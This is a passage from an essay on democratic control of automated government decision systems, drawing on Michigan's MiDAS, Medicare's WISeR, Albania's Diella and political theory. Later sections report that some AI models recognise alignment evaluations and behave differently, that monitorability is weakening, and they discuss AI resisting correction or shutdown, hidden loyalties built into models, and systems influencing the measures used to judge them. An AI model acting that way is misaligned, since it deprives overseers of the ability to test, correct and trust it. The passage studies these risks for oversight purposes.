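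Michigan did not suspend collection while people challenged its decisions. A judge temporarily ordered it to do so for pandemic overpayments under appeal, according to the business association SBAM. Under another settlement, the state had to reimburse people for money it had collected before it resolved their protests and appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024)). Suspension would have protected Bauserman, who protested in time, but not Broe, who didn't know about the finding against him because the agency had posted it to an account he no longer used. To protect people like Broe, an agency would have to wait to collect until it had evidence that they had received the notice.

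A legislature can protect people against an automated system as a whole by giving its authorisation an expiry date. It could authorise the system for three years, after which the system must stop unless the agency persuades the legislature to vote for renewal. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that human institutions must hold the power to dissolve an artificial authority, and that using this power must not require abilities they lack. An expiry date meets this condition well because legislators can let the authorisation lapse without understanding the model or proving that it is at fault.

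Rost's historical example is the Roman dictator, whose emergency powers ended after six months. Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after 16 days. Modern emergency powers often last much longer than anyone intended. An American national emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents have always renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Legislators could renew permission for software just as routinely, particularly if claimants would go unpaid when it lapsed. Expiry dates also make suppliers charge more, since they can't be sure of keeping the contract.

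A threat to let the permission lapse is therefore believable only if the agency could do the work another way. Suppose it decides a million claims a year, and an official would need an hour for each. Replacing the software would then take about 606 full-time staff. The agency keeps 60, who decide a tenth of the claims by hand. At $90,000 each, they cost $5.4 million a year. When the agency has to stop using the software, each of them stops deciding claims and trains three recruits for eight weeks. The enlarged staff then trains the rest, and the office reaches full strength after 16 weeks. By then, about 280,000 claims are waiting. An agency with no experienced staff would have nobody to start the training.

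Keeping a tenth of the old staff is therefore not enough. The agency also needs an emergency rule, such as paying existing claimants the same amount they last received until someone can review it. This will overpay some of them, but they will still have money for food while they wait.

The 60 officials would also be useful while the software was running, because the agency could compare their decisions with the software's. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) argues that people need to keep only the skills their role requires, such as the ability to interpret a result, contest it or take over. Staff at a benefits office can forget how to add up payslips by hand, but the office still needs people who can judge whether a worker had good reason to leave a job.

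Officials can practise for a system failure. America's aviation regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, so that they keep the skill. A benefits office could switch its software off for one day a month to see which claims its staff can't decide without it. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of skill loss, people who must do a fifth of their tasks without a highly capable AI keep 92 per cent more capability than they otherwise would. The model also predicts that a society which had delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover it. Both figures follow from the model's assumptions rather than measurements of any real workplace, and the second is hard to believe of benefits work, which a recruit can learn in weeks from someone who still knows how to do it.

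Releasing a system in stages costs less than any repair afterward. Michigan opened its new system one function at a time, which limits technical trouble but doesn't test whether decisions are right. To test the decisions, an agency can run the software on real cases for some months without acting on the results, while officials decide the same cases. The agency has to pay for both the software and the officials' work, and wait longer for its savings. If Michigan had done this with MiDAS, officials who checked only 20 of its automatic fraud findings could have expected to find 17 of them wrong.

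### Whether the power to stop is enough

On Pettit's account of freedom, a power can dominate people even if the public can take it back at any time. A slave whom a court will free in two years still has a master until then. Michigan could have stopped MiDAS on any day between October 2013 and September 2015, but that did not help Bauserman, who had no way to make the state do it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) draws a comparison with elected representatives. Citizens can delegate lawmaking and still govern themselves, but only while they can understand, criticise and replace their representatives.

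A government must also be willing to withdraw a failing system. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge in Michigan, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Charette writes that Michigan's unemployment agency kept defending MiDAS despite internal warnings, while 64 per cent of the fraud claims were under review or being overturned. Meanwhile, penalties were bringing in tens of millions of dollars. An agency that profits from a system's mistakes is a poor judge of when to withdraw it, so a court, an auditor or the legislature should also be able to order its suspension.

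Being able to halt the system still matters a great deal, because the other safeguards all depend on someone working out what has gone wrong. An official can't sensibly override a result without a reason to doubt it, and a claimant can't win an appeal without knowing what to contest. A legislature that sees 26,000 appeals waiting can halt the system first and look for the cause afterwards, provided the system can't resist being shut down. If MiDAS made its automatic findings at an even pace, halting it a year earlier would have spared people about 17,000 false accusations of fraud, even if nobody yet understood why it was making them.

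The more lasting harm a wrong decision can do before it is reversed, the less an agency can rely on reversing it. If software underpays a pensioner by $20 a month, the agency can find the error by checking a sample of cases, then pay her the arrears with interest and leave her little worse off. But repayment will come too late for someone who could lose her home, so a decision that puts it at risk should not take effect until she has had a real chance to contest it.

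## Who controls the system

Whether a tenant gets that chance depends on who can change the system that refused her. When a caseworker turns someone down, the caseworker can be identified and has a manager. When the refusal is automated, at least five groups of people could have changed the outcome, and some of them may never have heard of the housing agency.

### Who can change what

Suppose the agency bought its housing-supplement model, with the pass mark of 0.50, from a supplier. The supplier's software uses another company's language model to read tenants' letters.

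| | What they can change | Who would notice | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The statute, the budget, the permission to automate | Anyone who follows the debate | Voters, and sometimes courts |
| Minister | Regulations and the choice of system | Claimants' groups, if the minister publishes the order | The legislature or a court |
| Officials who set the threshold | The pass mark | Often only colleagues | The minister or an auditor |
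| Supplier | The code and the factors it uses | The agency, if it tests each release | The agency, through the contract |
| Developer of the language model | How the model reads a letter | Possibly nobody | The supplier, while the old version is still on offer |

People near the bottom of the hierarchy have the least formal authority, but they can often act faster and with less scrutiny. A legislator who wanted to cut spending on the supplement would have to defend the cut in a debate, while an analyst could make the same cut by raising the pass mark. If 40,000 tenants apply each year and 3 per cent of them score between 0.50 and 0.52, raising the pass mark from 0.50 to 0.52 denies the supplement to 1,200 people.

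A developer's change can be harder still to trace. In May 2025 somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok without permission, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed quickly because the answers were public and bizarre. But if a new version of a language model became slightly stricter about what counts as hardship, nobody at the agency would have made the change, and each tenant would see only her own refusal.

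Outsiders often can't find out which companies supply government AI systems. US agencies filled in the vendor field for 115 of the 445 systems they class as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, and some of those entries are phrases such as "Vendor proprietary" rather than names. Agencies may have built many of the other systems themselves, but the blank fields don't show which ones.

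### Companies that earn money when Medicare doesn't pay

In one American programme, suppliers have gained much more power than the table suggests. Traditional Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people, has mostly let doctors treat patients without prior approval. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year trial in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor can request approval beforehand, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment. Either way, a technology company, one for each state, reviews the case with the help of AI.

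CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains how the companies earn their money. When a company refuses advance approval and the refusal stands, CMS takes what Medicare usually spends on that service in the area and reduces it by the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. The company receives 25 per cent of the remainder, multiplied by 100, 95 or 90 per cent depending on its quality score.

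If Medicare usually spends $8,000 on a procedure and used to refuse 5 per cent of the claims for it, the company earns $8,000 × 0.95 × 0.25, or $1,900, for a refusal and nothing for an approval. The worst quality score reduces the payment for a refusal to $1,710.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this design discourages wrongful refusals. A company gets one payment per patient for a given service, bears the cost of every resubmission, and loses the payment if the doctor later gets the refusal reversed. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or expel a company.

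The payment rules penalise a company when its refusals are overturned, but it still earns money from a wrongful refusal if the doctor gives up. For example, a company might correctly refuse 1,000 requests and earn $1.9 million. If it then wrongly refuses 300 more and doctors get half of those reversed, its total rises to about $1.97 million, less whatever the resubmissions cost it, even if its quality score falls from the best band to the worst. The prospect of losing the contract is a much stronger deterrent than the quality score, so patients depend heavily on how closely CMS audits.

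### Who makes the final denial

The software can't refuse a treatment on its own. A licensed clinician must review the request first, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the recommendation comes from this person, "not a machine". But the company supplies the clinician and earns money from the refusal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, questions whether these clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026).

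The regional contractor that processes Medicare claims issues the formal denial. The Government Accountability Office found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the contractor must follow the company's determination, so WISeR effectively transfers the power to decide to the company. The contractor is in much the same position as the Australian delegates who approve aged care levels they can't change.

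A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition. But she can use Medicare's appeals process only after she has performed the procedure, submitted the claim and been denied payment by the contractor, so a patient whose doctor won't risk working unpaid never gets to appeal.

### The records and the agency's reply

The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued CMS for records in March 2026 and in September published about 1,000 pages, including the contracts and internal status reports. In the first three months, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. One request waited 83 days for an answer that should take three. About a month before the launch, Ohio's supplier, Innovaccer, told CMS that it had not fully tested its software and would approve every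 request automatically until it was ready. That plan would have let one supplier's delays suspend the government's policy for a whole state.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced another 800 pages of records in October. They include warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes these warnings. Genzeon had 459 cases in New Jersey awaiting a decision letter and took responsibility for the backlog. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. It blamed technical problems after a hurried start and said they had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions, and it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay over a late website.

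The records are strong evidence of a rushed launch, but they don't establish how often the companies wrongly refuse treatment. CMS chose services that it thinks doctors overuse, so many refusals might be correct, and some may be due to missing paperwork. An independent recheck of a random sample of refusals would show how many were wrong. The delays are better documented. Hanson cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, where approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that the hospitals used to complete in about two weeks.

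CMS's published defence predates the October records. In it, CMS says that clinicians make every refusal, that Medicare's coverage rules have not changed, and that WISeR spares patients procedures that could harm them. The agency's warning letters help its case a little, because they show that it caught several of the failures within weeks.

Congress had less opportunity to object. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the health department should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect. Submission would have given Congress 60 days to reject the notice by a special procedure. The department replied that the notice was only guidance. By then WISeR had been running for more than four months. In June, Democratic lawmakers were still asking CMS for data (Olsen 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

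In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress left the ban out of the stopgap spending law that runs until 11 December. An agency created the programme with a notice, but its opponents need both houses of Congress, and usually the president, to end it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI avatar named Diella would become a minister and take over awarding public contracts. The plan is appealing because Albania has a long history of corruption in public purchasing, and officials who don't choose the winning bidder can't sell that decision.

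Diella's documented work was much more limited than its title suggested. It had started that January as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain documents. Rama said that it would take over purchasing in stages, but by the end of 2025 the government had not identified any contract that Diella had awarded. A presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

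Even a system that did award contracts would need people to write its criteria. Suppose one bid to build a road costs €9 million and scores 70 out of 100 for quality, while another costs €10 million and scores 90. If the cheaper bid gets 100 points for price and the other gets 90, the winner depends on how much weight people give to price and quality.

| Weights | First bid | Second bid |
|---|---|---|
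| Price 70%, quality 30% | 91 | 90 |
| Price 60%, quality 40% | 88 | 90 |

When software scores bids for a government contract, a corrupt official who knows roughly what a friend will bid can choose the scoring weights to favor that friend, without bribing any evaluator. Automation has then moved power from the many people who judge bids to the few who configure the system. It can also reduce that power if the government publishes the weights before bidding opens and can't change them afterwards. Losing bidders can then check the calculation, whereas bribed evaluators leave no comparable record.

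The people who configure the system also need watching. Diella came from the state's information technology agency, whose director and her deputy were under house arrest in December 2025 while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated them on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concerned the agency's own purchasing, not Diella.

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Michael Livermore thinks that Albania may be one of the more defensible cases for automation. But he argues that government purchasing is also political. An official who gives a contract to a relative is corrupt, but contracts can also help a new community enter political life, and local officials who award them can build alliances against the government. A governing coalition that locks in an automated system may remove this source of opposition along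 with the bribes.

This is a weak defence of discretion in purchasing, because ruling parties also use contracts to reward their supporters, and a legislature can write help for disadvantaged firms into the published criteria. Livermore's wider argument is stronger. He thinks liberal democracy depends on friction within the state, where people argue with their superiors, demand reasons and stall.

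### Orders that need many hands

In September 1972 a White House lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe. If Walters had agreed to investigate, he would still have needed managers and auditors to open the files, and any of them could have refused, stalled or called a reporter. If software chooses whom to audit, carrying out the same order may take only one person who can edit the selection rules.

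The more officials an order needs, the harder it is to keep secret. If it needs 200 officials and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 1.8 per cent. If it needs five, the chance is about 90 per cent.

Livermore's remedy is to preserve institutions in which people really argue. He doesn't think isolated workers clicking "approve" would be enough. Some governments are moving the other way. More than 148,000 US civil servants had left by August 2025. That month, the government's chief information officer said AI was "100%" how the administration planned to make up for departing staff, according to a news report cited by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group.

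Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took this reasoning to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whom sufficiently capable AI could replace. They fear that leaders will deploy systems loyal to them personally, that someone will build hidden loyalties into a model, or that a small group will have sole access to the most powerful systems. These are forecasts, concerned mainly with armies and AI companies rather than benefits offices. But a hidden loyalty is the hardest change for a housing agency to detect, since the agency sees only what the model does in the cases it tests.

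*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how states could come to neglect their citizens without anyone planning it. States look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Replacing people with AI may be sensible in each case, but together the replacements weaken that need, much as oil revenue lets some governments neglect their taxpayers.

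Pensioners are a difficult case for this argument because most no longer work, yet their votes give them great political influence. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes matter only while officials, judges and soldiers respect the result. If so, the danger is greatest where AI replaces the people who enforce the law, and much smaller where it replaces clerks who copy addresses into case files.

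### Officials who obey and officials who obstruct

Past cases are less reassuring than the calculation. Many officials and lawyers worked on Robodebt, and some of them knew it was probably unlawful, but it ran for years. In July 1942 a German police commander in occupied Poland ordered a battalion of about 500 men to shoot Jewish civilians, and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen accepted the offer at first. Officials share the same superiors, careers and prejudices, so their decisions to refuse are far from independent, and 200 officials may offer little more protection than five.

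Officials also defy lawful orders. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences after the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. A program would have issued them. Davis's ability to disobey gave her the kind of power over the couples at her counter that republican theorists object to, because their right to marry there depended on her will.

An agency can keep much of the benefit of human resistance without giving every official a veto. Even people who obey an order can later testify about it, and Australia's Robodebt inquiry relied on what officials remembered and had written down. The law can protect those who report an order to an auditor or a journalist. It can also require officials who refuse an order to explain why in writing, so that a court can quickly decide who is right. Kim Davis, the Kentucky clerk who refused to issue marriage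 licences in 2015, lost in court within weeks, and her deputies began issuing them.

### Building the refusal into the software

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for tell them to. They call an agent that would break the law out of loyalty an "AI henchman". They argue that the law could impose duties on agents without giving them any rights, and that the case for imposing such duties is especially strong when agents exercise state power.

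An agent of this kind might have declined to audit Nixon's opponents, and it would have given the Kentucky couples their licences. Robodebt would have been a harder test. The department insisted for years that income averaging was lawful, so an agent that accepted the department's reading of the statute would have sent out the debts. If it had insisted on its own reading instead, it would have been acting as an unappointed court. A workable compromise is for the agent to stop and refer the question to a lawyer outside the department.

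Two hundred copies of one model also provide less protection against abuse of power than two hundred officials, because the copies will tend to interpret a statute the same way, as if they were a single official. Whoever can retrain the model can also remove its refusal to carry out improper orders, so someone independent would have to test it after every update.

The proposal does nothing about power that is lawful but uncontrolled. If a statute lets a minister halve everyone's housing supplement overnight, a law-following agent will carry out the cut. Livermore wants officials who would at least object to such an order.

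### Keeping control in public hands

The easiest remedy is to publish the rules and a log of every change to them, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who approved it. The analyst who raises the pass mark to 0.52 would then have to give her reason publicly. For a language model, a log entry such as "new version" would show almost nothing about how decisions had changed, so the agency would also have to run the same few thousand test letters through both versions and publish how many results changed.

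Auditors need access to the system itself, because a log is only as reliable as the people who keep it. American open-records law is a poor substitute because, as the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* explains, it covers only records that an agency controls and lets suppliers claim trade secrets. These limits may partly explain why the lawsuit over WISeR has produced contracts and emails but left important questions about the AI unanswered. An agency should secure access for its auditors before it signs the contract, while it still has leverage.

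Public ownership would remove the profit from refusing a treatment and weaken the excuse of trade secrecy. It is possible for language models too. In 2025, Switzerland's public universities released one called Apertus, with documented training data, and an agency could keep a fixed version of it for as long as it liked. But although public ownership protects well against suppliers, it protects poorly against the government, because it gives ministers and officials more power. Robodebt was a government scheme, and a state agency built Diella.

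Several suppliers can check one another if their work overlaps. WISeR has six companies, but a patient in Washington can't choose the one that covers Ohio, and all six earn money the same way. CMS could send a sample of each company's refusals to another company and pay it a flat fee to check them. The two companies would need to use different language models, so CMS should ask every bidder which model it uses.

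## What happens to these conditions as AI becomes more capable

Auditors, judges and rival suppliers can restrain a system only if they can tell when it is wrong. That becomes harder as the system can work out more than they can work out or verify. But a wider capability gap also strengthens the case for letting the system decide. If software judged hardship better than any caseworker, an official who overruled it would usually make the decision worse.

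### The case for obeying a better judge

Joseph Raz's outcome theory offers the strongest argument for giving such a system authority. *The Problem of Authority* asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz answers that following the authority must help people act on the reasons they already have, a condition he calls the normal justification thesis. It must also be more important to get the matter right than for people to decide it themselves, and they must be able to know that the authority meets these conditions.

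A tenant who applies for a housing supplement has reason to claim only what the law allows her and leave the rest for others. If she worked out the amount alone, she might claim $450 when the law allowed her $300. She loses little by letting someone else calculate it, unlike choosing a spouse, which most people would rather do themselves, even badly. So if a system calculates the amount better than she or a caseworker could, she has reason to follow it. The argument doesn't depend on who built the system or whether it reasons like a person, and it gets stronger as the system improves.

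However, Raz judges authority separately for each matter. In his example, a pharmacologist who knows more about drugs than the government does may not have to obey its judgement of which drugs are safe, although she must still stop at red lights. Similarly, a system that calculates supplements very well does not gain authority over how much the state should spend on housing.

Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises the account for requiring that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. People may be able to form such beliefs about an AI system by checking its results, even when nobody can follow its reasoning. Patients can similarly choose a good surgeon without understanding surgery, by finding out how many of her patients recover. A benefits agency could randomly assign half its claims to the system and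 half to staff, then have independent researchers count how many tenants in each group lose their homes within a year.

### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. To anyone who claims authority because they know best, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it until the patient agrees. Danaher adapted Estlund's argument about rule by experts to algorithms.

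Estlund accepts that some people understand politics better than others, but argues that the people who would have to obey can reasonably reject any particular group as the experts. Giving graduates extra votes might produce wiser laws, but graduates may also share prejudices that nobody has yet identified, and a voter could reasonably suspect this. The same objection applies to AI systems. The four leading models that Engel tested gave different answers to moral dilemmas, so somebody would have to decide which model was most reliable, and citizens could reasonably dispute the choice.

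A legislature can still authorise an AI system because of its skill, just as a patient can ask a doctor to operate, but the system's right to decide comes from the vote. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. His conclusion fits the common intuition that a parliament may set tax rates even if a panel of economists would set better ones.

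Pettit's objection applies even if a legislature voted to authorise the system. If the legislature then lost the ability to notice when it should withdraw permission, it would have given its citizens what Pettit would call a kind master, however wise and generous the system was. Raz and Pettit are partly answering different questions. Raz wants to know whether the tenant has reason to accept today's decision, while Pettit wants to know what she and her fellow citizens could do if tomorrow's were worse. A good track record helps answer Raz's question far more than Pettit's.

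### When the checks fail together

Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume rulers and ruled have minds of roughly comparable power. John Rawls wanted citizens to be able to follow the justifications for political power. Pettit wants them to be able to recognise and contest its misuse, and Raz's account requires them to be able to judge an authority's record.

To see what happens without this assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited mandate, which human institutions can dissolve and must regularly renew. He assumes the system is at least trying to do its job. It still fails four of his six tests for reasons he calls structural, meaning they would remain no matter how the system was built. He thinks better institutions could fix two of these failures. The other two would need new political theory, because nobody has worked out what public justification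 or popular control would be with such a gap.

| Test | What goes wrong under a wide gap | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't assess reasons beyond their understanding | New theory |
| Non-domination | People can't effectively contest or direct the system | New theory |
| Subsidiarity (leaving to lower levels what they can handle) | The system does everything better, so its mandate keeps growing | Firm legal limits, enforced by independent review |
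| Resilience | The state depends on a single system | Several systems that check one another |
| Accountability | Overseers can't judge the answers they receive | Technical progress, perhaps |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | The system could resist | Technical progress, perhaps |

Rost argues that checks which used to be independent would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see whether it met its inflation target, question its governor and eventually replace him. But if overseers can't evaluate an AI system at all, they can't follow its explanations, judge its answers or tell when it deserves a sanction.

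Suppose a caseworker, a tribunal and an auditor each miss 30 per cent of the wrongful refusals they check. If their errors are independent, only 2.7 per cent of wrongful refusals get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if all three miss the same 30 per cent because those mistakes are too subtle for any human to spot, then 30 per cent get through, and hiring a fourth human checker won't help.

Rost's conclusion that these checks fail across a "radical" gap is almost true by definition, though, because he calls a gap radical at the point where overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep the checks working. He does rebut a different charge of circularity, that a superintelligence was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory, by showing that the same tests give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Commission. But this doesn't tell us which decisions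 would ever reach the radical point, since a system may be far beyond its overseers at some tasks and still give answers they can fully check on others.

### When checking is easier than deciding

Much administrative work, like a sudoku, is easier to check than to do. An AI system can therefore be far better than people at searching records without its findings becoming harder to check. Suppose a tenant's file contains 3,000 pages of bank statements, letters and medical notes. On page 2,114 the system finds a letter in which her bank admits freezing her account by mistake, which explains two late rent payments. Caseworkers don't have time to read the whole file, but they can check the finding by reading that letter.

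Decisions based on a published formula are even easier to check. If the formula calls for half of $600, anyone can confirm that the answer is $300. Public bodies make millions of decisions that consist mostly of establishing facts and applying known rules to them, and people may always be able to check these decisions, however capable AI systems become.

But refusals are harder to check than awards. One letter can prove that the tenant had a good excuse, but if the system reports that nothing in the file supports her claim, the caseworker would have to read all 3,000 pages to confirm this. An agency should therefore make the system cite the page behind every fact, and it should treat a finding of "no evidence" as provisional until the tenant has had a chance to search the file.

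Checking a result doesn't settle the questions about procedure and authority that Lazar raises in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). These questions are easy to answer for the $300 supplement, because the legislature passed the formula and anybody can read it, but much harder for a judgement that nobody can reconstruct.

Policy choices can't be checked against a correct answer. A council with another million dollars might spend it on families in temporary housing or on pensioners in cold flats. An AI system may forecast the effects of each choice better than any official, but the council must still decide how much a child's bad year matters compared with a pensioner's. People could prove the system wrong about that only if they all accepted the same standard, and they vote because they disagree about the standard.

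### Citizens with AI of their own

A tenant with her own capable model faces a much smaller gap. She can have it search the 3,000 pages for anything the agency's system missed, and it needs to find only one relevant letter, which a human can then read. Courts and legislatures could use models in the same way. Rost notes that several systems checking one another might change some of his results.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, gives some support to this idea. In its experiment, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. Two language models that had the text argued for opposing answers, and a tool confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. People who followed the debates chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people without help. A tribunal might similarly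 judge between an agency's model and a claimant's, even if it knew less than either. But every question in the experiment had a right answer that could be found in the text, just as the bank's letter can be found in the file. Debates about how to weigh one group's hardship against another's have no such answer to find.

Different models may also make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If this pattern continues, claimants' models will become worse at catching the mistakes of the state's models just as the state's models become too capable for humans to check.

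Unequal access to AI is easier to fix. A tenant with a free chatbot may face an agency with the best model on the market, but a legislature could pay for claimants to use an equally good one that the agency doesn't control. It would also have to pay for the reviewers needed to handle surges of AI-written claims. People might still defer to their AI assistants, as Danaher worries, but many clients already defer to their lawyers and benefit from having them.

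### One supplement at three levels of capability

Suppose the published formula again gives the tenant $300 a month. The legislature could instead tell the agency to award up to $400 according to "hardship", and let a model decide. The model might decide about as well as a good caseworker, or better than any official.

| | Fixed formula | Model equal to a good caseworker | System no official can match |
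|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Legislators vote on the formula itself | They vote to let a model interpret "hardship", and can read samples of its work | They can judge it only by its results |
| Reasons | Her income, her rent and the sum | The facts that counted, which staff can test by changing the file | A true explanation may be impossible to follow |
| Override | Staff correct wrong facts | A caseworker can judge the case about as well as the model | Overriding usually makes things worse, unless the official has facts the system lacked |
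| Appeal | A tribunal corrects the figures | A tribunal can judge hardship afresh | A tribunal can correct facts but has little basis for changing the judgement |
| Reversal | Staff can do the sum by hand | Trained staff can take over | Staff can take over, but more decisions will be wrong |

The middle column resembles ordinary administration. If the model awards $340 and a caseworker would have awarded $360, the difference is like one between two caseworkers. A tribunal can settle it, provided the agency funds real review and keeps staff who know how to judge hardship.

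Suppose the more capable system awards the tenant only $120. In a randomized trial with the same total spending, 200 of 10,000 tenants lost their homes within a year when the system set their awards, compared with 400 of 10,000 when staff set them. The caseworker thinks $120 is far too low, but given these results she is probably wrong about who will lose their home. On Raz's account, she and the tenant both seem to have reason to accept the figure.

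But the statute was about hardship, and the trial counted evictions. The system may have predicted that this tenant will pay her rent by skipping meals. She would keep her home, so she would count as a success. Researchers could count missed meals in the next trial, but only if they thought of it. Rost warns that a sufficiently superior system may be the only one able to tell whether a measure captures what people care about, and that it could also influence the figures people use to judge it.

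People may also object to a decision that passes every trial. Abiri argues that decisions without justifications people can understand look arbitrary even when they are correct. If so, an agency could seem less legitimate even as its decisions became more accurate.

A legislature could limit the damage by making the formula a minimum. The system could then raise the tenant's award above $300 for reasons she can't follow, but could not cut it below $300. If the budget is fixed, the guarantee would take money from tenants who might need it more. But tenants would not depend on an inexplicable judgement for money the law had promised them, and anyone could check that they received it.

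### A housing budget at the same three levels

Suppose a council has $12 million for rent support in three districts with 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 poor tenants. A formula that pays the same amount per tenant gives the districts $6 million, $3.6 million and $2.4 million. A councillor for the smallest district can object that rents are higher there, and everyone will understand her objection. The council votes on the rule and can replace it next year.

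A model as good as the council's own analysts might recommend moving $1 million from the largest district to the smallest, forecasting that this would prevent 40 evictions. The analysts can test its assumptions, and the council can override the plan by changing or rejecting it. Individual tenants usually can't appeal, because no one has a legal right to a particular share of the budget. Tenants who dislike the plan have to persuade councillors or replace them. The process is much the same with human advisers.

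A more capable system might recommend cutting rent support by $4 million and spending the money on bus routes and dental clinics, and forecast that this would reduce evictions by a third within ten years. No analyst can explain why it would work, though the system's past forecasts have been excellent. Councillors can still legally refuse. But whenever they refuse and evictions rise, their opponents will blame them for ignoring the system, so in time they may approve whatever it recommends. Rost calls this voluntary expansion. Legislatures keep handing over tasks for sensible reasons, and elected bodies end up deciding very little, even though every step has democratic approval.

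The power to reverse decisions also gives less protection here. The council can close a bus route next year, but it can't bring back tenants who moved away when their support ended. It also can't learn from a single city how many evictions there would have been under the old plan. It could try the new plan in randomly chosen neighbourhoods first, if it had enough of them. A government can't make that comparison for a national budget, and the results of any ten-year plan will come after several elections.

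Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle whether to accept more hardship this winter for fewer evictions in ten years. The council could therefore ask the system for several budgets, each with a forecast of who would gain and who would lose, and make the choice itself. Whoever draws up the list would still have power, because the council can't choose a budget that nobody has proposed, so opposition parties and tenants' groups should be able to produce rival budgets with systems of their own.

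### Whether capable systems can be tested and corrected

These comparisons assume that a system behaves in use as it did in testing, and that it stops when people tell it to. Researchers have begun to measure whether either is true. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This kind of oversight already relies on AI, because developers often have one model review another's actions and written reasoning.

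*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the institute's tests of leading models before release. Many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The paper also reports that AI agents have recently misbehaved in real incidents, including one during the institute's own testing.

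Some models also recognise when they are being tested. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes a good result weaker evidence of how it will behave once deployed.

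This problem affects staged tests more than the random trial of housing awards, because the trial uses real claims and a model would have little to tell it apart from ordinary work. But a trial of routine claims will rarely include the unusual situation in which a system does something dangerous. An agency therefore needs both kinds of test, even though staged tests are becoming less reliable.

The findings mostly concern agents that carry out long tasks using tools, for example to browse the internet or run code. A model that only returns a hardship score has far fewer ways to misbehave, and staff can switch it off without its cooperation. The findings matter more once an agency gives an agent access to its records and payment system.

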